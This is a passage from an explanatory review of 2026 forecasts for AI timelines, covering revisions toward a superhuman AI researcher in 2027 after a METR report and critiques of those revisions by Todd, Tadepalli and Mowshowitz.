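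The forecast timelines began to shorten in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little.

The large revision came on 10 November, five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar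 work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

A lasting doubling of the pace would justify this change, but a jump at Mythos alone would not, because the August forecast could already reflect it. If the milestone was due at the end of 2028, about 26 months away, doubling the pace brings it forward to December 2027. If the pace instead rises by a factor of 1.4, METR's estimate for all developers, the milestone arrives around May 2028. These dates are rough, partly because the earlier forecast already assumed some acceleration.

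Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent pace in a straight line, which assumes a drift break but no further acceleration, and got a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. They also looked at only the runs of their own model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which is how they read METR's findings. The median for those runs is earlier, February 2027, because they also include further acceleration. The forecast moves later if the runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

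Filtering the runs treats the figure of 1.7 as known, but even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. To raise the probability from 4% to 50%, a report like METR's would have to be about 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it. If the report were five times as likely, the probability would be only 17%. The old model may have been wrong to give the speed-up so little chance, but Lifland and colleagues could not reach firm conclusions about what had gone wrong.

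Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most groups, including AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd's own projections from the earlier trend were also too slow. This favours a faster drift, though many of these forecasts concern the same few models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the revision went too far. Anthropic may also have expanded the computing power it uses for experiments. If this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts the gains Anthropic staff report. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest AI instead of returning to GPT-5.2.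 From this, Tadepalli calculates that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, enough to speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

If Tadepalli is right about the cause, the drift may still have risen, but there is less reason to expect it to keep rising. That would weaken the February 2027 forecast more than the straight-line one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

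The forecast for automating all white-collar work also depends on the assumption that AI which excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings provide no evidence for this. Excelling in other fields may depend on collecting data in them, which faster AI research would not necessarily speed up.
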